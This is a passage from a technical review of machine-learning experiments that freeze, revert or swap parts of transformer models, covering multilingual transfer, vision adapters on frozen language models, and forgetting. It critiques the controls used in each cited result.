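| English | 85.3 | 78% |
| Portuguese | 61.3 | 93% |
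| Spanish | 52.3 | 100% |

The paired symbols are the most informative case. In the version without nesting, every token appears a second time some distance later, but the text is otherwise random, with no grammar or meaning to learn. Yet training on this text closed almost half of the gap. Nested pairs, which close in the reverse order they opened, as brackets do, were no better. Much of what a frozen core contributes to a new language may therefore be a general ability to keep track of earlier tokens, which is hardly knowledge of language.

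The comparison with random words probably exaggerates these gains. In random text, earlier words don't help predict the next one, so a core trained on it doesn't need to learn to remember them and may even learn to discard them. A core with untrained random weights would have been a useful second baseline. The music and code scores are also hard to compare with the others, because those cores trained on 23 million and 9.5 million tokens instead of 100 million.

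The results for human languages are evidence that cores also learn something more specific. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky took 49 features of sentence structure, such as word order, and counted how many each of twelve languages shared with Spanish. The number of shared features accounted for 78% of the variation in perplexity. Vocabulary can't explain this, since the embeddings were retrained for every core. The relationship disappeared among the languages least like Spanish, but training a core on any of them still worked better than training it on code.

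Music also appears to help newer models. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) reports that attention weights trained on music transfer particularly well to language, and suggests that they carry the ability to track long-distance dependencies. This would fit the results for paired symbols.

The similarity of the languages seems to matter much less when the core is trained too. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021) continued training all the parameters of Swedish, Dutch, Finnish and Arabic models on English. These models averaged between 75.5 and 77.9 on a set of English tasks, compared with 73.0 for a model trained on the same English text from scratch. Starting from Finnish, which is unrelated to English, worked about as well as starting from Dutch, a close relative. The transferred models were better than the from-scratch model at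 judging word senses but hardly better at representing sentence structure. The gain may not have required knowledge of another language, because the transferred models had trained for longer in total and Gogoulou and colleagues did not test models first trained on music or paired symbols.

### When new embeddings are not enough

In *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining*, Chi, Huang and colleagues (2021) took an English model and trained it on 94 languages at once. The vocabulary was new, but words that the English model already had started with their old vectors. The table compares this model with one trained from scratch and with two variants.

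| Model | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDiQA | XNLI | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 47.3 | 39.9 | 26.8 | 57.9 | 77.8 |
| English body and embeddings, all trained | 57.9 | 51.5 | 39.7 | 64.6 | 83.2 |
| English body and embeddings, body frozen | 45.2 | 41.1 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 81.7 |
| English body, random embeddings, all trained | 43.5 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 76.1 |

The English model with its body frozen beat the one trained from scratch on three of the five tasks, but it scored below full training on all five, by 10 to 13 points on three. The body of an English model is evidently useful for many languages, but it needs to change to work well for them.

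The last row is more surprising. Although every parameter could train, the English body with random embeddings did worse than no pretraining on four tasks and worse than the frozen body on all five. The embeddings' starting values therefore mattered more here than whether the body could change. Training was short for so many languages, and a longer run might have reduced the difference.

Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023) give a stronger warning in *Embedding Structure Matters*. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on about a hundred languages, and replaced its large vocabulary with a small one for a single language. They then trained either the new embeddings alone or the whole model, from several starting points. The table gives average accuracy at labelling parts of speech in eight languages. The unmodified XLM-R scored 86.4.

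| Starting values of the new embeddings | Only embeddings trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2 | 72.4 |
| Old vectors for shared tokens, others random | 75.9 | 80.9 |
| Same, but others drawn to match their script and position in the word | 82.5 | 91.3 |
| Same, but others built from similar old tokens | 84.8 | 91.7 |

Training only the embeddings from random starting values failed in every language, although the same method had worked with Artetxe's English core. Downey and colleagues attribute the failure to the way XLM-R's embeddings form separate clusters for different scripts. The frozen core is adapted to vectors from the cluster for the text's script, and random vectors start out far from all the clusters.

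This is a failure of training rather than evidence that the core lacks general knowledge. The same frozen core scored 84.8 when its new embeddings started from better values, so good embeddings for it existed. Random starting values also did badly when the core was not frozen. An experimenter who tried only random values would have reached the implausible conclusion that a core trained on a hundred languages is less general than one trained on English.

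Even with better starting values, training only the embeddings was not enough for some languages. With the best method in the table, training the whole model instead added just 0.1 points for Russian and 0.3 for Hebrew, but 18.5 for North Sami and 27.5 for Erzya. XLM-R's training data included a great deal of Russian and no Erzya. New embeddings therefore seem to be enough only when the core has already been trained on the language. The evidence isn't conclusive, because there is also less Erzya text for building good starting values.

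### Frozen language models on pictures and number puzzles

If a core trained on English can serve other languages, it might also serve inputs that are not language. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of the language model GPT-2 and tested it on seven tasks. These included classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and proteins by shape, and working out nested operations on lists of digits (ListOps). For each task they trained new input and output layers, along with the position embeddings and the layer norm parameters, which rescale and shift each feature twice in every layer of the core. The trained parameters made up less than 0.1% of the network.

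The frozen model roughly matched fully trained transformers, scoring 38.4% against 38% on ListOps and 72.1% against 70.3% on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that language models learn computations that work for any kind of input.

A small part of the core was still trained, and it made a large difference. Training only the output layer gave 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the layer norm parameters raised this to 54%, then adding the input layer raised it to 60% and the position embeddings to 68%. On MNIST, adding the layer norm parameters raised accuracy from 23% to 96%. These parameters were added early, when there was more accuracy left to gain, but Frankle and colleagues had also found that rescaling random features can account for much of the performance of vision networks.

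The comparison with full training was also unfair because Lu and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.001, for nearly all their own runs. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best rate for each condition on separate validation data, and ran three seeds. They found that 0.001 was just below the point where full training broke down. They also fixed ListOps, because the original code had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets, making many problems impossible to solve. The table gives their accuracies in percent. CIFAR-10 LRA is a harder version of CIFAR-10 in which the network receives one grey pixel at a time.

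| Core | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Pretrained on text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random at first, trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Pretrained on text, trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training outperformed the frozen language model on every task, usually by a wide margin, contradicting the claim that the frozen model matches it. The results do support two weaker claims. The frozen core worked better with pretrained weights than with random ones on all four tasks. Pretraining on text also helped when the whole network was trained, though the benefit was clear only on the pixel-by-pixel task.

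Pretrained weights may outperform random ones for reasons other than stored knowledge. Lu and colleagues tried random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones. This raised MNIST accuracy from 91.7% to 97.2%, against 98.0% for the real pretrained weights, and ListOps accuracy from 34.3% to 37.4%, against 38.4%. On these tasks, most of the benefit came from the size of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered accuracy, so something else in the pretrained weights mattered.

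Tuning the learning rate had a similar effect. Rothermel and colleagues did this and got 98.0% on MNIST from ordinary random weights. Neither study combined the two controls, so it is uncertain how much of the 7-point advantage on ListOps and the 10-point advantage on CIFAR-10 LRA would remain against random weights with both the right scale and the right learning rate.

The type of pretraining also made some difference. On MNIST, a core trained only to recall strings of bits did almost as well as one trained on language. On CIFAR-10 it reached 62.6%, hardly better than a random core's 61.7%, while the language core reached 68.2% and a core trained on photographs reached 72.5%. Training on text may give a network some computations that are useful for images, though fewer than training on photographs does.

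### Image adapters on very large language models

Engineers build some vision-language models the same way, training only a small adapter between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill et al., October 2026) applied this method to text-only models far larger than GPT-2, including GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters.

Their encoder, with about 400 million parameters, came from the multimodal model Kimi K2.6. The adapter had about 50 million parameters and converted the vector for each patch of the image into one that the language model could receive in place of a word. They started with the adapter that had connected the encoder to its original language model and adjusted its output using the words that the two language models shared. They trained it first on 131,072 conversations about images and then with reinforcement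 learning on 16,384 mathematics problems presented as pictures.

The main test was MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions about images from many academic subjects. Each model also answered the questions without the images, an essential control because a language model can often guess the answer from the text.

| Test | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2, image | Nemotron-3-Ultra, no image | Nemotron-3-Ultra, image |
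|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The adapter therefore added 14.5 points to GLM-5.2's score on MMMU-Pro, and the other 42.3 needed no vision. Guessing at random gives 12.2%.

To test how the size of the frozen language model affects performance, the team trained the same adapter design for four Qwen3 models. The models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 31.9%, 41.3%, 45.3% and 43.4% on MMMU-Pro, respectively. Since the encoder, adapter design and training data stayed the same, the improvement up to 14 billion parameters must come from the language model. The further jump to 57% is harder to interpret because the two largest models had different training settings and could write answers of up to 131,072 tokens, compared with 6,144 for the Qwen3 models.

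The two largest models scored almost the same, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because they reached a ceiling set by the test. Their own result with GLM-5.3, which scored 62.9% with the same recipe, is evidence against this, although the settings for generating answers differed slightly.

Comparing several images remained difficult. All the training conversations used single images, and seeing the pictures raised GLM-5.2's score on BLINK's multi-image tasks by only 1.8 points. It gave no usable answer in 44.5% of cases with images, compared with 1.7% without them. The paper's conclusion that such comparison does not emerge at any size is too strong, given that Nemotron gained 8.8 points.

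The frozen core does not rule this ability out either. The team trained GLM-5.2's adapter further on 1,000 examples of a single task and joined each question's images into one picture. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding the same point in two photographs, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging visual similarity. Other abilities improved less. Accuracy at matching parts of objects that serve the same function rose by 10 points on BLINK but fell by 2.8 on examples held out from training. Accuracy at judging which of two surfaces is lighter in colour rose from 27.6% to 35.8%, still below the roughly 42% GLM-5.2 had scored without any image. Each test used only one seed, so the persistent failures might reflect the training data or the encoder as much as the language model.

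The core's size may matter for some of these tasks. With the same extra training, the score for matching corresponding parts of different objects rose 16.5 points with GLM-5.2 but only 1.4 points with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The training curves also show that an experimenter could easily stop too soon. In the Qwen3 runs, the loss plateaued for hundreds of steps before falling sharply, in one case from 0.75 to 0.50 within 27 steps. In four versions of the 14-billion-parameter run, which differed in how the image entered the prompt, the drop came between steps 647 and 1,230.

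### Does the input layer translate or do the work itself?

In the image systems, most of the recognition seems to happen in the encoder and adapter. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the adapter's output in GLM-5.2, and it separated objects from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Using the output of any of the language model's 78 layers raised the score by at most 0.03. They also measured how a small change at each image position would affect the final score for particular words. By this measure, patches showing a dog favoured "dog" over "grass" from layer 12, many layers before the layer's own vectors resembled the output vector for "dog".

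In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen encoder to a frozen 2-billion-parameter model with a purely linear adapter. Image vectors came to match the features that the model uses for text only around layer 18 of 26. This seems to be the opposite finding, but the two results are compatible because a vector can carry usable information before it resembles a text vector. In GLM-5.2, the average image vector and the average text vector had a similarity of only 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the end. The early signal may be peculiar to GLM-5.2, as the smaller Qwen3 models showed nothing comparable.

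"Translation" fairly describes the adapter's role in only part of the task. The encoder had already learned from images what a dog looks like, so the language model did not need to know. Answering a question about an accounting table also takes knowledge and reasoning, and the score on such questions rose with the size of the frozen language model. A single benchmark score combines the contributions of the encoder and the language model.

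Experimenters can separate the contributions of the frozen core and the trainable layers by replacing only the core. If a random core does as well as the pretrained one, the trainable layers and the network's architecture are enough for the task. The random core's weights should have a suitable scale, and the learning rate should be chosen separately for it, since both made a large difference with GPT-2. Removing the core is a simpler check. On MNIST, a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels scores about 92%, the same as Lu and colleagues' untuned random core, so that core added almost nothing. If a system has to answer in English, a random core would fail because it can't produce English, so cores of different sizes or with different training make a better comparison.

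Another option is to freeze the input layer too. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-2 a random input layer and trained only the output layer on ListOps. The pretrained core scored 33% and a random one 17%, a difference that can only come from the core's weights. The result is fragile, because the pretrained core scored only 15% in another experiment in the same paper that also trained just the output layer. When the layer norm parameters were trained as well, two pretrained layers scored 36% and two random ones 16%, but six pretrained layers scored 38% and six random ones 35%, so a deep random core can evidently make up for much of what pretraining provides.

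A pretrained core that beats a random one may still hold only general computational abilities rather than knowledge of language, as the results with paired symbols showed. A core trained on sequences of paired symbols is therefore the right baseline for any claim about grammar. For claims about meaning, swapping embeddings after task training is a better test than a low loss on new text. The swap works only if the new embeddings fit what the core learned from the old ones, whereas new embeddings can lower the loss just by recording which words are common.

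A poor score also needs controls. Training new embeddings for a core that was trained on the target language shows how much performance is lost to the retraining itself, and this loss was large in the English agreement test. Training the embeddings from several starting points shows whether good ones exist but are hard to find, as they were for XLM-R. Only the loss that remains after both checks is evidence that the core lacks something the new language or kind of input requires.

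## Freezing ranges of layers in large language models

The experiments with new embeddings treated everything between a network's input and output as a single core. According to a popular hypothesis about large language models, this core has three parts. The first layers convert text from any language into a shared internal form, the middle layers process that form in the same way for every language, and the last layers convert the result into words of the output language. If so, a model that learns Javanese should need to change mainly in its first and last layers, and its middle layers should hold knowledge that is general across languages.

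Researchers arrived at this idea by observing trained models. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) applied the output layer of Qwen-3-32B to vectors from inside the network to see which words each layer would produce if it were the last. These words were mostly English until about layer 55 of 64, whatever the language of the prompt. After that, words in the prompt's language started to become more common. The paper also compared the average vector for an English prompt with the average vector for its translation. For Spanish and French, the similarity was about 0.99 from layer 6 to layer 55.

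The second measurement lacks a baseline because the team did not report how similar the vectors for unrelated prompts were. Average vectors can be similar even when the inputs have little in common, as with the image and text vectors in GLM-5.2. Observing a finished model also cannot show which layers have to change when it learns a language, but freezing layers can test this.

### Training from the front, the rear and both ends

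Salim and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 instruction-answer pairs translated into Javanese or Sundanese with Google Translate. They varied how many layers they froze, starting from the front of the network, from the rear or from both ends. They then tested whether each model understood the new language by having it translate single words into French, German, Russian or Chinese, and whether it could produce the language by having it translate words from those four.

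When the model had to produce Javanese, training the last ten layers gave high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement. When it had to understand Javanese, training a growing range of layers from the front soon came close to full training. Starting from the rear hardly helped until the range was long enough to include the front layers. Training the rear layers also gave poor results on sentiment analysis and on primary-school questions about the language, which require more understanding than writing.

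This reversal, like the one in the Czech–Estonian translation models, rules out the explanation that one end of the network is simply easier to train. The front layers could also have compensated for the frozen layers above them, but training ten front layers did not enable the model to produce Javanese.

The embeddings were trained with the front layers and the output layer with the rear ones, so they may account for part of the contrast. They can't account for all of it, because they were trainable at every step of a sweep and accuracy still rose as more layers were trained. All the runs used one random seed. Each step of a sweep is a separate training run, so a single lucky run would stand out from the curve, but the results for French, German, Russian and Chinese come from the same trained models and are not independent replications. Javanese and Sundanese are also related languages.

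Training both ends at once worked best. With the first four and last four of the 32 layers trainable, the model came within 2–3% of full training. Salim and colleagues tested whether the position of these eight layers mattered by moving the two groups inwards in three steps, from layers 0–3 and 28–31 (counting from 0) to layers 12–19 in the centre. Word translation got worse as the layers moved inwards, and training the eight central layers gave about the same score as no training. Repeating the sweeps with low-rank adapters gave the same patterns.

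Training the two ends one after the other also worked, though the end trained first lost some of its benefit. Training the rear first lowered performance by almost 10% on tasks that required producing Javanese. Salim and colleagues suggest forgetting as a cause, but a change in the inputs to the rear layers would also explain the drop, even if the rear layers themselves stayed the same.

So freezing the middle layers does little harm to performance, and training only the central ones improves it little. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result would be the same if the model did not use those layers. The tests were also fairly simple, and Salim and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may matter more for reasoning or mathematics. Developers who use the recipe do not always follow it throughout. *Enemray* freezes 30 middle layers while training the model on Hassaniya text but later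 adapts all 42 layers during instruction fine-tuning, so the finished model does not show whether the middle layers could have stayed frozen throughout.

### Training only the last layers

Many models answer in English even when they can write in the language of the question. Tamo and colleagues tried to correct this by training only the last two or three layers of Qwen-3-32B, which hold 1.5 billion of its 32 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 business questions with worked answers in five languages. In the test below, the instructions were in English, the question was in another language, and the model was supposed to answer in the language of the question. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of answers in the right language, and the second is the score on the task.

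| Test | Before training | All layers trained | Last layers trained | Random layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.9 / 78.8 | 99.6 / 74.4 | 98.3 / 1.7 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 6.8 / 57.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 | 53.8 / 0.0 |
| Questions on a text (XQuAD) | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 53.5 | 97.9 / 1.1 |

Changing the last few layers was enough to fix the language of the answers, but it improved their content less reliably. In a second model, Bloom-7.1B, full training raised the MMLU score from 22.3% to 33.7%, while training only the last layer lowered it to 21.1%.

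The control with random layers is hard to interpret because training damaged the model. The model would have kept its original scores if those layers had not changed, but its accuracy fell to almost zero. Full training changed the same layers without any such collapse. The team reports one learning rate for its fine-tuning runs, and a lower one might have prevented the damage. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the random layers could have learned to control the output language.

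Tamo and colleagues also report that the similarity between languages in the middle layers was the same after training as before. It could not have changed, because no trainable parameter fed into those layers, but they take the result as evidence that the effects of training stayed local.

### Combining mathematics and language by swapping layers

Fine-tuning on mathematics is one way to test what the middle layers do. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and another on general, non-mathematical instructions in a target language. In the language copy, the attention weights of the first and last few layers changed most. In the mathematics copy, the first 16 of the 32 layers hardly changed.

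They then restored the first five and last two layers of the mathematics copy to their original values, and the copy kept its improvement. Since the improvement did not seem to depend on the changes in those layers, they put the outer layers of the language copy there instead, with some averaging where the two copies met. They did not train the combined model further. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM in the target language.

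| Language | Original model | Language copy | Mathematics copy | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping layers helped in Swahili and Telugu, but in Bengali and Japanese the mathematics copy did better on its own. Bandarkar and colleagues note that Llama already handled Japanese fairly well and that their Japanese copy had improved little, so its layers had little to add. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so one percentage point is two or three problems. A model trained on the Swahili and mathematics data together in a single run scored 32.1, almost as high as the combined model.

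The method doesn't find a sharp boundary between language and mathematics. Taking three, four or five layers from the front of the language copy worked about equally well, as did taking none, one or two from the rear. Later work suggests the boundary also depends on the language. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) took a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason in English and moved its layers 13–22 into versions trained to reason in other languages. The combined models kept reasoning in French, German, Spanish and Swahili, but about 60% of the Chinese reasoning switched to English midway. Moving only layers 13–20 solved the problem.

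Which layers to take from the language-trained copy also depends on the model. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) combined layers from a copy trained on a language with layers from a copy given safety training in English. It took eight front and four rear layers from the language-trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, but four front and eight rear layers from that of Qwen 3 8B. Measuring each layer to choose its source individually beat this fixed division in 11 comparisons and lost in 10, so it added almost nothing.

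### Assigning mathematics and language to different parameters

Layer swapping discards many of the changes that each copy learned. Freezing prevents those changes from being made, and Bandarkar and colleagues expected it to work better than swapping. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They reserved the outer layers for language and the middle layers for mathematics, in three slightly different ways.

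For English mathematics, they either froze the parameters reserved for language or trained everything and reverted those parameters afterwards. As a control, they froze or reverted the middle layers instead. The table gives accuracy on the English version of MGSM, averaged over the four models. Without any training, accuracy was 78.4%.

| Parameters kept at their original values | Frozen during training | Reverted after training |
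|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| First 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| First 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| First 6 and last 2 layers, and attention in every layer | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Middle layers (opposite split) | 78.2 | 78.9 |

The results rank in the order the hypothesis predicts. Training only the middle layers gained most of what full training did, while training only the outer layers gained nothing. But full training gained only 1.7 points, which is about four problems out of 250 for each model. The gap between freezing the outer 12 layers and freezing the middle is 1.6 points, also about four problems.

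Averages like these can shift easily. In the paper's detailed results, full training on the same mathematics data scores 81.3 instead of 80.1, presumably because that figure averages a different set of runs. Full training on the Bengali, Swahili and Telugu instructions, which contained no mathematics, raised the English mathematics score to 79.9. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than from learning mathematics.

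The control also trains fewer layers than the split it reverses, 12 rather than 20 in a 32-layer model. A matched control would train the first ten and last ten layers. The experiment makes it plausible that mathematics training relies more on the middle layers, and the pattern holds in both columns, but the evidence is too limited to establish this.

On mathematics in the three target languages, the models scored 19.0% before training and 20.4% after full training on mixed data. Training the two sets of layers in alternation, each on its own data, gave 21.0%. Swapping layers between fully trained copies gave 21.5%, but only 20.4% when Bandarkar and Peng froze the layers that the swap would later discard. Freezing avoided training those discarded layers, but it removed most of the advantage of swapping.

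### Why reverting can do better than freezing

Write F for the layers that are to keep their old values and T for all the others. Full training changes both, from (F₀, T₀) to (F₁, T₁). The two methods then give

reverting: (F₀, T₁)

freezing: (F₀, T₂), where T₂ comes from training T with F fixed at F₀.

The frozen run could also have reached the reverted network, so if training found the best possible T, freezing could never end with a higher training loss than reverting. In the two-weight network that has to compute 12x, reverting the first weight to 2 after full training makes the network compute 7.7x, while freezing that weight from the start gives exactly 12x.

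Better results from reverting must therefore come from how training proceeds, or from a difference between the training loss and the test. Bandarkar and Peng favour the first explanation. Extra trainable parameters can make it easier to find good values for the rest, even if the experimenter later discards the extra changes. They compare this with pruning, where training a whole network and then removing weights works better than removing the same weights before training. They also noticed that runs with fewer trainable parameters converged slightly more slowly, which puts freezing at a disadvantage when every run makes one pass through the data.

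This leaves the question of why reverting does so little harm. If the changes Δ_F and Δ_T are small, the new loss is approximately

L(F₀ + Δ_F, T₀ + Δ_T) ≈ L(F₀, T₀) + g_F · Δ_F + g_T · Δ_T,

where g_F and g_T are the gradients at the start. Each set of changes then makes its own contribution, and removing one leaves the other intact. Bandarkar and Peng used very small learning rates on models that had already had extensive fine-tuning, so the approximation may hold quite well. Their table agrees with it. Keeping only the changes in the middle layers preserved 1.4 points of the gain, and keeping only those in the outer layers preserved 0.5. The sum, 1.9, is close to the 1.7 points from keeping everything. In the two-weight network the changes are large compared with the weights, so they depend on each other and reverting one does serious harm.

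Compensation may also be a disadvantage of freezing. Trainable parts tend to change more when others are frozen, as they did in the German patent models. These larger changes can lower the training loss while doing more damage to abilities that the new data do not exercise. If the experimenter instead trains every layer and then reverts F, the remaining layers have made only their own share of the changes.

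Larger changes can make layers from different runs incompatible. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) temporarily trained models to predict the next word, then returned them to their usual task of filling in hidden words. Freezing layers 0–7 during the detour lowered the final F1 score from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing layers 8–14 left it at 61.2%, so the early layers evidently had to change. But copying the early layers from a model trained on next words into one trained on hidden words produced a model worse than either, because the later layers had adapted to different early layers.

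Freezing F lets the other layers compensate during training, while reverting F tests whether a model that has already learned the task depends on the changes in F, without letting the other layers adjust. A large loss after reverting can mean that those changes mattered or that the reverted layers no longer work well with the others. Reverting also takes much less compute, since one trained model is enough to test many ranges of layers. This makes it easy to pick a range that happens to do well on the test set, so the choice needs checking on new data.

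### Thirty-two languages and two kinds of task

Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, used both methods on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They continued its pretraining on 25 billion tokens of text in 32 languages from five families. Perplexity in these languages improved from 10.2 to 7.2, and the translation score rose from 33.3 to 53.7 chrF. Accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, fell from 69.9% to 60.2%.

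To find out which layers had caused the damage, they moved a group of layers G part of the way back to its old values and left every other layer as trained:

θ_G(α) = θ_G(old) + α · (θ_G(new) − θ_G(old)).

The group keeps its new values at α = 1 and returns to its old ones at α = 0. For the middle 19 layers, comprehension fell steadily as α rose, by a total of 7.7 points. A further experiment reverted six layers at a time to their old values. The table gives the changes relative to the trained model.

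| Layers reverted | Comprehension (points) | Translation (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Reverting layers 10–15 recovered more than half of the lost comprehension but made translation worse. Late layers had little effect on comprehension but a large effect on translation, which fits the idea that they produce the output.

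The last two rows show why these losses are not reliable measures of knowledge. The two ranges share five of their six layers, yet reverting layers 27–32 caused more than twice as large a loss as reverting layers 28–33. Either layer 27 alone was very important, or the newly trained layer 33 could not work with the old layers directly beneath it. If the second explanation is right, most of the loss came from that mismatch rather than from missing knowledge.

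Translation scores also depend on more than knowledge of a language. For the Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages, reverting layers 27–32 hurt translation into English two to four times as much as translation out of English. It should have done the opposite if the late layers had mainly learned to produce the new languages. The original model's scores were already strange, at about 26 chrF from Slavic languages into English and about 41 in the other direction, though English should be the easier language for it to write.

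A likely reason is that the original model often failed to present its translation as the test required. Ahuja and Blevins scored only the first line of each answer, so a model that wrote something else first would do badly however well it could translate. Translation into English from 22 languages outside the training data improved from 31.8 to 51.3 chrF, although comprehension and perplexity in those languages got worse. The model had therefore probably learned to give its answers in the expected form, rather than learned the languages better. Some of what the late layers lost when reverted may have been this ability to format answers.

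### What happened when the chosen layers were frozen

Ahuja and Blevins next tested whether the same ranges were worth freezing from the start. They trained a separate model for each language family, and froze layers 10–15 for the comprehension test and layers 5–10 for the translation test. The table gives averages over the five families.

| Model | Comprehension (%) | Translation (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
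| Original | 69.9 | 33.3 |
| One model for all languages | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| The same, with the range reverted | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| One model per family | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| The same, with the range reverted | 71.2 | 45.2 |
| The same, with the range frozen | 71.1 | 43.1 |
| Average of the five family models' weights | 71.1 | 47.3 |

Freezing and reverting both raised comprehension scores to about 1.5 points above ordinary training and slightly above the original model. Perplexity was only a little worse with layers frozen, at about 7.6 instead of 7.3, so the models still learned most of what they otherwise would have.

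On average, reverting layers improved translation and freezing them made it worse. These averages include the Austronesian model, which returned no text in 57.5% of cases. Without that model, the average score was 48.9 chrF with ordinary training, 51.0 with reverting and 47.7 with freezing. Freezing lowered the score most for the Romance languages, from 54.9 to 49.5, while reverting the same layers raised it to 56.4.

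The comparison has some weaknesses. Ahuja and Blevins chose the ranges using the model trained on all languages, which had lost almost 10 points of comprehension. They then froze those ranges in family models, which had trained at a lower learning rate and lost almost none, so there was little to recover. The frozen runs also had somewhat different limits on training length from the ordinary ones, and all the results come from a single model and seed.

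The experiment also did not include a comprehension test with six other layers frozen. Averaging the weights of the five family models, which treats all layers alike, did as well on comprehension as freezing layers 10–15. The benefit of freezing may therefore come from keeping the model close to its original weights in any layers, rather than in these six specifically.

The best range depends heavily on the training run. Restoring layers 27–32 of the Austronesian model to their old values raised translation from 25.0 to 40.3 chrF and cut the share of empty answers to 7.0%. In the model trained on all languages, reverting the same layers caused the largest loss.

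### Are the middle layers general across tasks?

The middle layers appear to hold general knowledge as long as the model is learning a new language and the test is fairly simple. Llama 2 learned Javanese nearly as well with 24 middle layers frozen as with none frozen. In Bandarkar and Peng's experiments, training only the parameters reserved for language raised the score on target-language mathematics to 19.8%, compared with 20.3% when all parameters were trained on the same data.

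In the same experiments, mathematics training seemed to require changes in the layers that could stay unchanged during language training. So a range of layers can work for many languages without retraining but still need to change for a new skill.

Reverting layers 10–15 of Gemma lowered scores for translation into English in all five families, by 2.9 to 11.0 chrF, but lowered scores for translation out of English by at most 1.3. The trained model had therefore come to depend on changes in its middle layers for translation, a language task that the hypothesis assigns largely to the layers at the two ends. Part of this dependence may come from the form of the answers, or from a mismatch between the reverted layers and those around them. Whatever the cause, the best layers to leave unchanged for comprehension were not the best ones to leave unchanged for translation.

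Developers still have little guidance on which layers to freeze. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) describes the usual approach as trial and error. Ahuja and Blevins recommend first reverting ranges of layers in a trained model to find candidates for freezing. In their experiments, this predicted a useful range for comprehension but not for translation, so a developer would still have to train a model with the chosen layers frozen and test it on the tasks that matter.

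## Freezing to find where old abilities are lost

Freezing can also help explain why a model loses old abilities when it learns something new. If a model learning Korean forgets less English with one component frozen, changes in that component must have contributed to the forgetting. Han and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. Using the loss-based measures of learning and forgetting given earlier, they define a component's causal share as the fraction of forgetting that disappears when that component alone stays at its pretrained values:

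causal share = 1 − forget(component frozen) / forget(nothing frozen).

They also report what the freeze costs:

change in learning = learn(component frozen) / learn(nothing frozen) − 1.

If freezing a component reduces forgetting from 0.6 to 0.4, its causal share is 33%. If the same freeze reduces learning from 0.50 to 0.45, the change in learning is −10%. The causal share is negative when freezing increases forgetting, which can happen if the other components do more damage as they compensate for the frozen one.

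### Forgetting English while learning Korean

Han and colleagues trained six models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean without mixing in any old text. They measured forgetting on English text and program code. They sorted the weights of the input embeddings, the output embeddings and the body (everything in between) into three bands by how large each weight's gradients had been in an ordinary run. Then they froze one band of one component at a time.

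The table leaves out the smallest model, which behaved differently. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of forgetting removed, and the second is the percentage change in learning.

| Model | Output embeddings, lowest band | Equally many body weights | Body band that cost most learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 / +5.2 | 11.2 / +7.5 | 56.3 / −40.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 / +2.0 | 0.4 / +0.2 | 43.8 / −23.8 |
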